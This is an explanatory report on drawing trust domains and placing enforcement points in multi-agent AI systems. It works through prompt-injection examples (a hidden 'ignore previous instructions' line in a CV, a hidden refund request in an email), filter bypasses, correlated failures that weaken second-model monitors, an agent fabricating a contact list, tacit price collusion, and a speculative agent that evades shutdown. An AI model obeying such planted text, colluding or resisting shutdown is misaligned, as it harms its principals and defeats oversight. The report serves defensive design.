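# Trust domains in multi-agent AI systems: how they are drawn and where controls must sit

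## What a trust domain is and what AI agents change

A trust domain is a part of a computer system whose members are subject to one policy and one authority. The idea is older than AI agents, but designers of multi-agent systems now use it to decide which agents may accept each other's claims without verification and where the system must check them.

An agent here is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools and observe the results in a loop. Suppose a shop runs one agent that reads customers' email and another that can issue refunds. When the email agent sends the refund agent a message that a customer is owed £200, the refund agent could act on it as it would on an instruction from the shop's manager, or separate software could look up the purchase first. Without that check, anyone who can write a persuasive email might get a refund they aren't owed. But checking every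 exchange between every pair of agents would add delay and engineering work. Dividing the system into trust domains lets the shop decide where to require checks for whole groups of agents at a time.

### Principals, boundaries and checks

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The word comes from older work on access control. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses it for the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so for "the unit of accountability". If an agent books travel for an employee, its principal could be either the employee or the employer. The designer has to pick one, because the choice determines whose permissions the agent may use.

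To *trust* a component is to let a policy depend on it. A component can be trusted without being *trustworthy*, that is, without deserving that trust. In *What's your definition of 'trust boundary'?*, a Threat Modeling Connect discussion among security practitioners, one contributor gives the example of a remote call-centre worker who can see customers' social security numbers. The company trusts the worker to keep them secret, which means it could be harmed if the worker disclosed them, and it might not notice the disclosure.

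A *trust boundary* is the line between two trust domains, where identity, permission and content must be checked before they are accepted. Practitioners disagree about what the line means. Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday* takes three meanings from an academic paper (levels of trust, assumptions about what an attacker can do, and facts about deployment) and adds a fourth, in which a boundary is a separation between principals that exists only because a control creates it. The fourth meaning is the most useful for agents, because under it a dashed line on a diagram is not a boundary until something enforces it. One participant in the practitioners' discussion compares this to the flood-fill tool in a paint program, where red poured outside a circle also fills the inside if the circle has a gap.

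An *enforcement point* is the place where software outside the model allows or refuses a request. An operating system acts as one when it decides whether a program may open a file. The classic standard for a good enforcement point is the *reference monitor*. The US standards institute NIST's *general reference monitor concept* traces the idea to a report of the early 1970s. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the relevant entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, gives three requirements. The mechanism must run on every request, so that nothing can bypass it. It must be impossible to tamper with. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, so that they can find any mistakes in it.

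*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies all three to an agent. Its monitor, ARM, is a proxy between the agent and the server that hosts the agent's tools, and every tool call has to pass through it. ARM runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot rewrite the rules. It checks each call against four layers of fixed, deterministic rules, and a refusal at any layer stops the call. The first property depends on the installation as much as on the code, though. ARM intercepts every call because the paper assumes a deployment with no other path to the tools. If the same agent had a command shell with network access, it might be able to reach the tools without going through ARM, even with the proxy unchanged.

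The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the policy. Anything outside it can misbehave without gaining more than the policy allows. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a design that trusts only four components: the runtime that observes and signs what agents release, the runtime's private key, the registry that admits organisations deploying agents, and the program that verifies the signatures. The design allows for everything else, including the agents, to be malicious.

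The most important choice is to leave the agents out of the trusted computing base. If the shop writes "never refund more than the customer paid" into the refund agent's instructions and enforces it nowhere else, the whole language model becomes part of the trusted computing base for that rule. The rule then depends on a component that cannot meet the third requirement, because nobody can analyse and test a large language model completely.

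### Two older meanings of "domain", and a newer one

Before AI agents, security engineers drew domains in two ways. One was administrative, based on who is in charge. CNSSI 4009, the glossary for US national security systems, defines a security domain as one that implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority. NIST's *security domain* lists this definition and several variants. One variant, from an international standard, requires only a common policy, not a single authority. Another requires a single authority and allows small domains to combine into larger ones.

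The other way comes from threat modelling, the practice of examining a design on paper to find how someone could attack it. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* describes how analysts added a fifth symbol, the trust boundary, to the data-flow diagram's symbols for flows, stores, processes and outside parties. The boundary is drawn wherever the level of trust changes. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the edges between the public internet and a private network, between containers, between separate processes, and between user and kernel memory. The last three can all lie inside one machine with one owner. Calls across a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and data that crosses it may need validation. Most practitioners seem to use the term this way. Threat Modeling Connect reports a 2024–2025 survey in which 64% defined a trust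 boundary as a grouping of things that share the same level of trust, or that all trust each other.

The two methods often agree, since authority and trust both tend to change at a company's outer edge. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an old case where they disagree. Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that let customers name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write any file there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

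In the administrative sense, this story has no internal trust boundary, because Tymshare ran the machine, the compiler and the billing file under one policy. In the threat-modelling sense, there is an obvious boundary between what a customer types and what the compiler may do with the system's own files. An enforcement point checked the request, but it checked the compiler's permission, even though the file name had come from a customer who had no such permission.

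Hardy's name for the compiler, a *confused deputy*, is now the general term for a component that someone leads into using its own permissions for a party that lacks them. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two parties and no way to keep the two authorities apart. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy prefers the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and permits its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

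A definition written with agents in mind has since reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) defines a trust domain as "a bounded policy and governance scope" in which agents, identities and credentials come under common administrative control or federated trust agreements. The document is an individual draft from March 2026, not a standard. It expired on 16 September 2026, and the IETF asks people to cite such drafts only as work in progress. Most of the draft concerns the gateways and tokens that carry identity from one domain to another.

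The mention of federated agreements makes this definition wider than the CNSSI one, since several organisations can share a domain if they have agreed on the terms. Speaking the same protocol is not enough to put two agents in one domain. The draft adds that membership of the same domain "does not imply universal trust between agents", and that each interaction still needs authentication and authorisation according to policy. This is hard to reconcile with the survey's preferred definition, in which all members of a group trust each other. For King and colleagues, a domain determines whose policy applies and whose credentials count. That policy may still require a check between two agents in the same domain, as it should have done between Tymshare's customers and its compiler. A designer therefore needs finer tests than any of these definitions supplies to decide whether one agent may rely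 on what another in its domain tells it.

The vocabulary is not yet settled. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a domain as the set of objects that a principal can directly access at a given moment. *AgentKernel* (2026) applies "trust domain" to zones around a single agent: the inputs it takes in, the protected core that holds its reasoning and memory, and the outputs it acts through. This report keeps the administrative meaning, one policy under one authority, and treats the differences in trust that threat modellers look for as a reason to split a domain that one authority runs.

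### What an agent is made of, and how one affects another

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. It divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text, including plans and requests to use tools. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop. It turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes back into input, and it may hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, which can include files, a web browser and a memory that lasts beyond the current task.

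The model is the only opaque part. The harness and the scaffold are ordinary software that engineers can read, test and restrict, so they can put an enforcement point in either one or further out, in front of the resource.

A *link* is any channel by which one agent can affect another. Links include direct messages, as well as any tool results, web pages and files that one agent writes and another reads. If the email agent saves a note in a shared folder and the refund agent reads it a week later, the two have a link, even if nobody drew one. According to *AgentKernel*, most current agent frameworks do not guard what passes into and out of an agent.

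### Instructions and data arrive as the same text

*Prompt injection* is text placed in what an agent reads that makes the agent follow someone other than its principal. The attacker needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

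The title of the post refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately so that the database engine never reads the input as a command. Operating systems have a comparable protection for memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how they can mark a region as holding either data that programs may write or instructions that the processor may run, so that planted data does not execute.

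A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the CV as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes, and predicts the next token from all of them together. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler was also a confused deputy, but its code wrote files in two distinct places, and a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model has no line of code where a programmer could do that.

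Tymshare's customer could only redirect one write that the compiler was going to make anyway, but text that reaches an agent can influence which tools it uses, what it uses them on, and how often. The agent's permissions, not the sender's, limit the damage. David C advises designers to plan as if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

In the shop, a customer's email contains a hidden sentence asking for a £200 refund to a new card. The email agent includes the request in its summary, and the refund agent pays. Both agents belong to the shop, the message between them can carry a valid signature, and the refund agent is allowed to pay refunds, so checks on the sender's identity and the receiver's permission both pass. Of the duties that threat modellers assign to a boundary, only data validation could have caught the request, and free text has no grammar that separates a harmless summary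 from a harmful one.

A better model may not close the gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and doubts that it is achievable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) expects that achieving it would stop a large share of injections, but not all. Part of the difficulty is that an agent on a long task deals repeatedly with several parties and sources, and has to act on what it reads. For this reason, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) objects to the view of injection as instructions embedded in data. A colleague's email asking for a later meeting is both data and a request that the agent may properly grant. Whether to grant it depends on who is asking and what that person may ask for, and the agent cannot determine either from the wording alone.

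Existing defences mark untrusted passages, process them in a separate context, or train the model to rank its instructions above other text. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that studies of these methods show partial risk reduction but no general solution. A filter that catches most injections is useful, but it is not enough for a trust boundary, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked injection and try again.

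*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that the reference monitor cannot be in the prompt. A rule written there reaches the model in the same input as the text it should control, and that text can override even a carefully worded rule. The check must be outside the model and cover every path. A second language model does not qualify as a monitor merely because it is a separate program, since it still reads text that the first agent controls.

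David C repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is easy to arrange for the email agent, which can read strangers' mail without having any power over money. It is harder for the refund agent, which reads what the email agent wrote after reading the customer's email. By the same rule, the refund agent should have no more power than the customer, so the shop can't pay any refunds until something other than a model has checked the claim against the order.

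## The tests that separate one trust domain from another

Five tests help a designer decide whether one agent, such as the shop's refund agent, may rely on another. They concern who governs an agent, who issues its credentials, what it can do, what it reads, and what could make it fail at the same time as another agent. The tests' results often differ because each test relates to a different kind of harm.

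### Governance, identity and permission

To apply the governance test, the designer finds out who can change an agent, who can stop it and who must answer for what it does. Two agents belong in the same domain if the answers are the same for both. Most of the evidence is organisational, such as who can edit the agent's configuration, who administers the machines it runs on and who signed the contract. Reid and colleagues, who build their three tiers of deployment on this test, want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. The power to stop an agent is worth testing as well as looking up, because any agents it has started to help it may keep running after someone shuts it down.

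A shared owner can make a system seem safer than it is. The shop governs both of its agents, but a stranger's words still reach the refund agent. The designer may also miss an agent. If a customer uses their own agent to write to the shop, the system contains an agent that the shop doesn't govern, as Reid and colleagues warn.

The identity test concerns who issues the keys, tokens or passwords an agent uses to gain access. The evidence is in the records and logs of the access-management system. If one issuer serves two agents, anyone who takes over that issuer can impersonate both. The test misleads when several agents use one service account, because the log then shows one name for all and nobody can trace an action to an accountable person. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers that distinguish each running instance, not just each type of agent.

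A valid credential does not prove that a request is proper. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent may take there. It tells security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

For the permission test, the designer lists the tools and actions an agent can reach. An agent's official tool list is weak evidence of what it can reach. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents routinely inherit their user's access to files, credentials and the network. It gives the example of `find`, a standard file-search program with an option that runs other programs, which an agent permitted only to search could use to do much more. The operating system provides better evidence at the points where it opens files,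 starts programs and makes network connections.

An agent may also use another agent as a confused deputy, tricking it into misusing its permissions. According to Reid and colleagues, this works particularly well on agents because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent that can start other agents might also launch one with permissions that the first agent lacks. The permission test therefore has to include what an agent can do through other agents.

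### Information

The information test covers the secrets an agent can read, which determine what it could leak, and the people whose text it reads, who could take control of it by prompt injection. To apply the test, the designer goes through everything that can enter the agent's context window (the text the model works from at one time), including documents, search results, tool output, saved memory and messages from other agents. The designer then identifies who can write to each source.

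Permission settings usually don't show the answer to that last question. Read-only access to a public list of bug reports looks harmless in the permission test, but it lets any stranger put instructions in front of the agent.

The common mistake is to check only the immediate source. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a client that connects to one tool server, which passes some requests on to a second. Text that an attacker plants on the second server reaches the client through the first, and the client can't verify the chain. The email agent's summary has the same problem, because the shop's own agent wrote it but a customer supplied the content. Some systems label content to keep track of its origin as it is passed along.

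### Shared fate

The shared-fate test checks for anything that could make two agents fail together: a common host, memory, credentials, base model or prompt. Deployment records show most of these, though a supplier may not disclose which model its product uses.

A failure can spread between agents that share a host, memory or credential. *When Child Inherits* (2026) examines agents that start subagents. A compromised parent can pass the compromise to its subagents through the memory they inherit. Ordinary errors can spread in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name in the shared file system. Other agents took the file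 as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Running on different models didn't protect the agents, because they all relied on the same file.

The same input can defeat two agents that share a base model or prompt, even if they never exchange a message. A firewall between them does not prevent this.

Using the same model doesn't by itself put two agents in one trust domain, because it doesn't give either agent access to the other's files. Taken literally, the shared-fate test would group every agent on a popular model together, including agents whose owners have never heard of each other. Two agents that share a fate shouldn't count as separate safeguards, but that doesn't justify letting them trust each other.

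### One coding agent, two customers

Suppose a software contractor runs two instances of the same coding agent, one to maintain a bank's code and the other to maintain a hospital's. They share a model and standing instructions, but each has a token that lets it read and change only its own customer's repository.

| Test | What the contractor finds | One domain or two? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The contractor configures both, can stop both and answers for both | One |
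| Identity | The contractor issues both tokens, but each instance acts for a different customer | One by issuer, two by principal |
| Permission | Each instance can change only one customer's code | Two |
| Information | Each reads different secrets, and text from different outsiders | Two |
| Shared fate | Both have the same model and instructions, and perhaps the same host and memory | One |

All of these answers are correct, but they differ because "one domain" has a different consequence in each row. Under governance, it means that one manager can shut everything down, and under shared fate, that one flaw can damage both customers.

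The contractor therefore has to start with the harm it wants to prevent. If the worry is that the bank's code will appear in the hospital's repository, the information test applies, and the instances need separate context windows, memories and working folders. If the worry is that someone at the bank could get the hospital's code changed, the permission test applies, and the separate tokens provide the protection. If the worry is that a model update will make both instances write the same security hole, separating them doesn't help. The contractor would need to try the update on one customer first, or test the code with something other than the model.

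The contractor could save money by serving both customers from one instance, with an instruction to keep their affairs apart. This would change nothing under the governance test. But Reid and colleagues explain that developers train most models to deal with a single user, and that a model has no reliable record of which information belongs to whom. They cite a study in which models summarizing meetings between several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit privacy instructions. Other work they cite found that models get worse at withholding information as an interaction goes on. They recommend a separate context window for each task and each principal.

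### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two practical rules combine the permission and information tests. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

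An agent with all three capabilities can read a planted instruction, fetch a secret and send it out. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook, because loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can be enough.

Willison is particularly worried about people who combine tools from different sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. He also gives an example in which a single MCP server, for the code-hosting site GitHub, supplied the whole trifecta. An agent using it could read public bug reports that anyone might have filed, read private repositories, and open pull requests, proposed code changes that can expose the contents of those private repositories. If the contractor's coding agent also reads public bug reports, each instance has the full trifecta even without counting the other customer.

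Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three and can't start a new session with a fresh context window, it must not run autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

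In the shop, a fraudulent refund need not reveal any secret, so a designer who checked only for the trifecta could miss it. The Rule of Two covers it because the payment system is sensitive and a refund changes state.

The rule depends heavily on what the designer counts as sensitive. Willison (2025), in his series *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state "safe". Such an agent can do harm without reading anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive category includes any system that matters to the user's security. He had in mind an agent that can act freely only because it is tightly sandboxed or cut off from production systems. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, a repository that feeds a bank's live systems is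 sensitive even if all its code is public.

### Splitting the three properties between agents

Meta's wording counts properties for each agent and each session, so a designer could try to comply by splitting them across agents or sessions. The shop has already done this unintentionally. Its email agent reads untrusted text, and its refund agent can access the payment system and change state. Neither agent appears to have more than two of the properties, yet the refund request hidden in a customer's email still succeeds.

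The split only hides the breach, because the refund agent has all three properties. The summary it reads contains content from a customer, so it too processes untrustworthy input. Meta's own examples support this reading. Its internal coding agent can reach and change production systems, so Meta filters everything that enters the agent's context by its original author. Meta also describes the aim as preventing an attack from completing the chain from untrusted input to sensitive access to an outside effect. That chain can run through several agents as easily as through one. Willison (2026) defines the trifecta for an "LLM-based system", which leaves even less room to avoid it by adding agents.

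*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes such a chain through two MCP servers that both work correctly. One fetches a web page containing an attacker's text, and the agent then reads a local file and sends its contents out over the network. Every message is well formed, and an inspector who examined either server alone would miss the chain.

Hegelich and colleagues tested a similar problem with 12 five-stage attacks. An idealised policy that judged each action separately against the agent's task missed four of them, because every step was within the task. A cruder rule with a single yes-or-no mark for untrusted content rejected 83% of legitimate workflows. Their own system, which also tracks what agents write to and read from their shared workspace, stopped all 12 attacks and allowed all 12 legitimate workflows. Because they built both the system and the test,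 and 12 cases are few, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would handle other attacks. The policy's four misses are more informative because the policy was idealised.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that checking agents one at a time can't be enough in general. It constructs two agents that each run part of a dangerous program and together compute the whole, though neither ever requests a dangerous program. A monitor that could read every agent's context would face the same problem as a monitor for a single agent, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safeguards and no view of the others'. The proof shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that they are common.

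Splitting does help if a control on the link stops an attack from passing between the agents. The shop could allow its email agent to pass on only an order number. The software that checks refunds against orders would then send any money due back to the card that paid. Even an attacker with complete control of the email agent could trigger only refunds that the software would approve anyway. Reid and colleagues describe a comparable method for secrets, in which agents handle placeholders and a trusted program fills in the real values after checking who may receive them.

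A filter that looks for suspicious text is a weaker substitute. Willison's post describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Checks between agents can still reduce the risk considerably. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of injection on a six-agent system, and four architectural defences together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. That is still too high for the refund agent, because an attacker can keep trying.

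The same reasoning applies to dividing one agent's work over time. Meta allows an agent to start with internet access and then make a one-way switch to internal systems, once the designer has disabled its communication. The agent may still have an attacker's text in its context, but it can no longer send anything out. A fresh session goes further by clearing the context, but it loses that protection if it begins by reading notes that the old session saved.

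### Whether a second model is an independent check

An obvious shortcut under Meta's exception for "another reliable means of validation" is to have a second agent approve the first agent's proposed actions. The more often the two agents fail on the same input, the less this check adds.

Suppose the first agent wrongly accepts one malicious request in ten, and the second would also miss one in ten. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of malicious requests. If they always fail together, both miss 10%, and the second agent adds no protection. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, both miss *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, both miss 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent failures.

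*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report by four of the researchers behind the Australian framework, calls the extreme case *monoculture collapse*. Agents built on the same base model can all fail on a single adversarial prompt, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

Using a different model doesn't remove the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

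Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, using a measure that corrects for chance, that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Replacing both agents with better models may therefore reduce errors while making the agents less independent.

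These figures describe what happens when both models are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they don't give the value of *ρ* in the formula. They are more relevant to a designer who treats agreement between models as evidence that an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by grading other models' answers against one model's answers. This method overrated models less accurate than the one used for grading, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

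Forecasts show a similar pattern, with a larger caveat. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. According to the paper, some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Surprising events also inflate the correlations, because an outcome that hardly anyone could have foreseen makes every forecaster err in the same direction.

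The evidence closest to a real checking task comes from *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation and ran 900 review sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the originals, and the reviewers were Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. When the same model reviewed an item in two separate sessions, 52.2% of all findings from the two sessions appeared in both. Between different models, the overlap was 37–46%. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

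Song cautions that the apparent gain from diversity may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The lightest model did no better than the original model checking its own work, and even the better pair missed more than four errors in ten. Song is the paper's only author, and his baseline data came from earlier studies that had not been peer-reviewed.

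The prompt may matter as well as the model. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied whether one model's errors on different questions rise and fall together. Ali detected no such pattern when answers were drawn independently, but it appeared when every question in a run shared the same random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This is a reason not to copy the first agent's prompt into the agent that checks it, although two independent runs of a model may still give the same answer to a particular question.

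All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can do worse damage by searching for one input that defeats both models. For the refund, the order lookup is a better check than any second model because persuasive wording has no effect on it. If only a model can do the check, a different developer's model with a separate prompt is a sensible choice, but the designer should still run both agents on the same attacks and count how often they fail together.

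### Combining the tests

The designer first lists the harms that matter for the system, then applies the tests relevant to each. Two agents share a domain only if none of these tests separates them. If the governance test groups the bank's and the hospital's instances together but the information test separates them, they belong to different domains. This gives the finest division that any of the harms requires.

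The list of harms limits how many lines the designer draws between domains. Without it, the designer could find some difference between any two agents and would end up with one domain for each. Every line needs an enforcement point that someone has to build and maintain. If the bank and the hospital both published all their code and the agents handled nothing else confidential, the contractor would still need a line to stop either customer from changing the other's code, but not to keep the code secret.

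Each line should be recorded with the test that produced it, so that reviewers know which lines to review when something changes. If the two customers merge and agree to share their code, the contractor can reconsider the line it drew for secrecy, but the line it drew for permissions stays until someone decides who may now change what.

The record also prevents people from relying on a line for a purpose it doesn't serve. Suppose the contractor starts another instance of the same agent, with read-only access, to review the bank's code. The permission test separates the writer from the reviewer, so the diagram shows a boundary between them. The entry "permission" shows only that the reviewer can't alter the code. The reviewer has the same model and instructions as the writer and may well miss the same flaws. Without that entry, a manager might take the boundary to mean that the review is independent.

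## Domains defined by who governs the agents

The governance test compares two agents at a time. Reid and colleagues apply it to whole deployments in a framework that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They classify a deployment by the minimum governance common to any two agents that interact. If a company fully controls nine agents and one of them exchanges messages with a stranger's agent, that pair determines the system's category because it has the least governance in common.

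The rule gives three tiers, each with its own basis for trust:

- *Singular governance*: one organisation governs every agent. Trust rests on provenance, because the organisation knows where each agent came from and how it was set up.
- *Federated governance*: several organisations govern their own agents but accept common rules. The shared framework mediates trust, so a member can rely on another member's agent without knowing it directly.
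- *Open environments*: the agents have no common authority or agreed rules. Trust is verified or absent, which means that an agent either checks a claim or doesn't rely on it.

Reid and colleagues built this framework from published research and from conversations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. They didn't test whether the tiers predict which failures occur, and they describe their lists of failures and controls as selective. The organisations they consulted rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. Much of the case for the second and third tiers therefore comes from simulations, older pricing and trading algorithms, and deployments in which one party is still a person.

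### One organisation in charge

A company's general assistant and its travel-booking agent form a system under singular governance. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks the assistant for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on the request in a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have shown the booking agent what was missing.

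The agents in this system misunderstood each other; nobody had attacked it. Such misunderstandings seem to be common. Reid and colleagues cite Cemri and others, who attribute roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. Errors also pass from one agent to the next. In a study by Barrak, one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the mistakes that reached them.

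The organisation can deal with all of this itself, because it can change the message format, read every log, test the agents together and stop any of them. But it may not be able to use that authority in time. Agents can make decisions faster than people can review them, and reviewers facing a constant stream of requests may start approving them by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch.

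### Several organisations under common rules

Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits. The suppliers still use human negotiators. If they used agents too, under a standing agreement with Walmart, the arrangement would be federated governance. Such a framework has two layers, an agreement and the infrastructure. The agreement sets out what members owe one another, who is liable and how they settle disputes. The infrastructure carries the messages and may also provide identities, logs and monitoring. Members can write the rules together, or a platform such as an online marketplace can set them.

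Agents from different organisations may attach different meanings to the same words. Reid and colleagues describe an order for coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent interprets the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Required fields would have prevented the travel booking failure, but they would not prevent this error because both agents have used the form correctly.

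Mistakes are also harder to undo when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000. If the buyer and seller were part of the same company, a manager could cancel the order. But a separate seller may already have allocated stock or shipped the hardware, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

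A third failure can benefit the organisations whose agents cause it. Sellers' pricing agents may each learn, by watching the market, that competitors match price cuts and follow price rises. Prices then settle above the competitive level without the agents exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Those algorithms weren't language models, and the evidence Reid and colleagues cite for agents built on language models comes from simulation.

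Reid and colleagues also allow an "organisation" in this tier to be a division or team, if it has its own governing authority. A bank's lending and fraud teams might therefore need a federated arrangement even though they share an employer. The classification therefore depends partly on the designer's viewpoint. From the board's position, the bank has singular governance because the board could order either team to stop its agents. But if the board would take a week to notice a problem, the teams should agree on their own rules.

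### No common authority

OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026, lets people build agents that check in for flights and use companies' customer-service systems. No register lists which counterparties are acceptable for such an agent. A record of good behaviour is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a hostile counterparty can be honest in small deals and cheat in a large one.

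In this setting, one party can pose as many, which is called a *Sybil attack*. An agent registers several identities and has them vouch for one another, so another agent that looks up its reputation finds endorsements that seem to come from many independent customers. Reid and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social platform for agents, where researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. This averages about 88 agents per principal, though the ratio doesn't show how many of them pretended to be independent.

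A compromise can also pass between organisations that have never dealt with each other. If an attacker adds hidden instructions to a tool on a popular public server, every agent that calls the tool reads them, and some agents will pass them on in summaries, so an organisation that has vetted all its own agents is still exposed. The most speculative failure in this tier is an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. The organisation that launched it could stop the copies it still controls, but nobody would have the authority to stop the rest.

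Reid and colleagues offer two ways to operate under these conditions. One is to restrict the agent to a narrow task and few tools, which may suit a customer-service portal or a system that reads insurance claims. The other is to let a more capable agent deal with peers that have adopted the same voluntary standards. They call this *polycentric governance*, meaning that several independent authorities operate in the same area with none in overall charge. The agent must be able to find such peers, verify that they meet the standards and connect to infrastructure that supports them.

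Most of that infrastructure is immature. Reid and colleagues cite Mastercard's Agent Pay as a working example. It launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. It is a slightly awkward example of an open environment because a card network sets terms for its members, so the trust it provides looks more like the mediated kind.

### Who can operate the controls

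The table matches the failures above with some of the controls that Reid and colleagues list. Each tier also has the failures of the one before it.

| Tier | Failure | Control | Who can operate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | A vague message loses a detail | Messages with required fields | The deploying organisation |
| Singular | An early error spreads | A check of the final result against the original request; saved states to return to | The deploying organisation |
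| Federated | Two agents read the same field differently | An agreed vocabulary; joint tests | The members, through their agreement |
| Federated | An agent makes a deal its principal no longer authorises | Approval before commitment; a cooling-off period | The buyer for approval; the marketplace for the cooling-off period |
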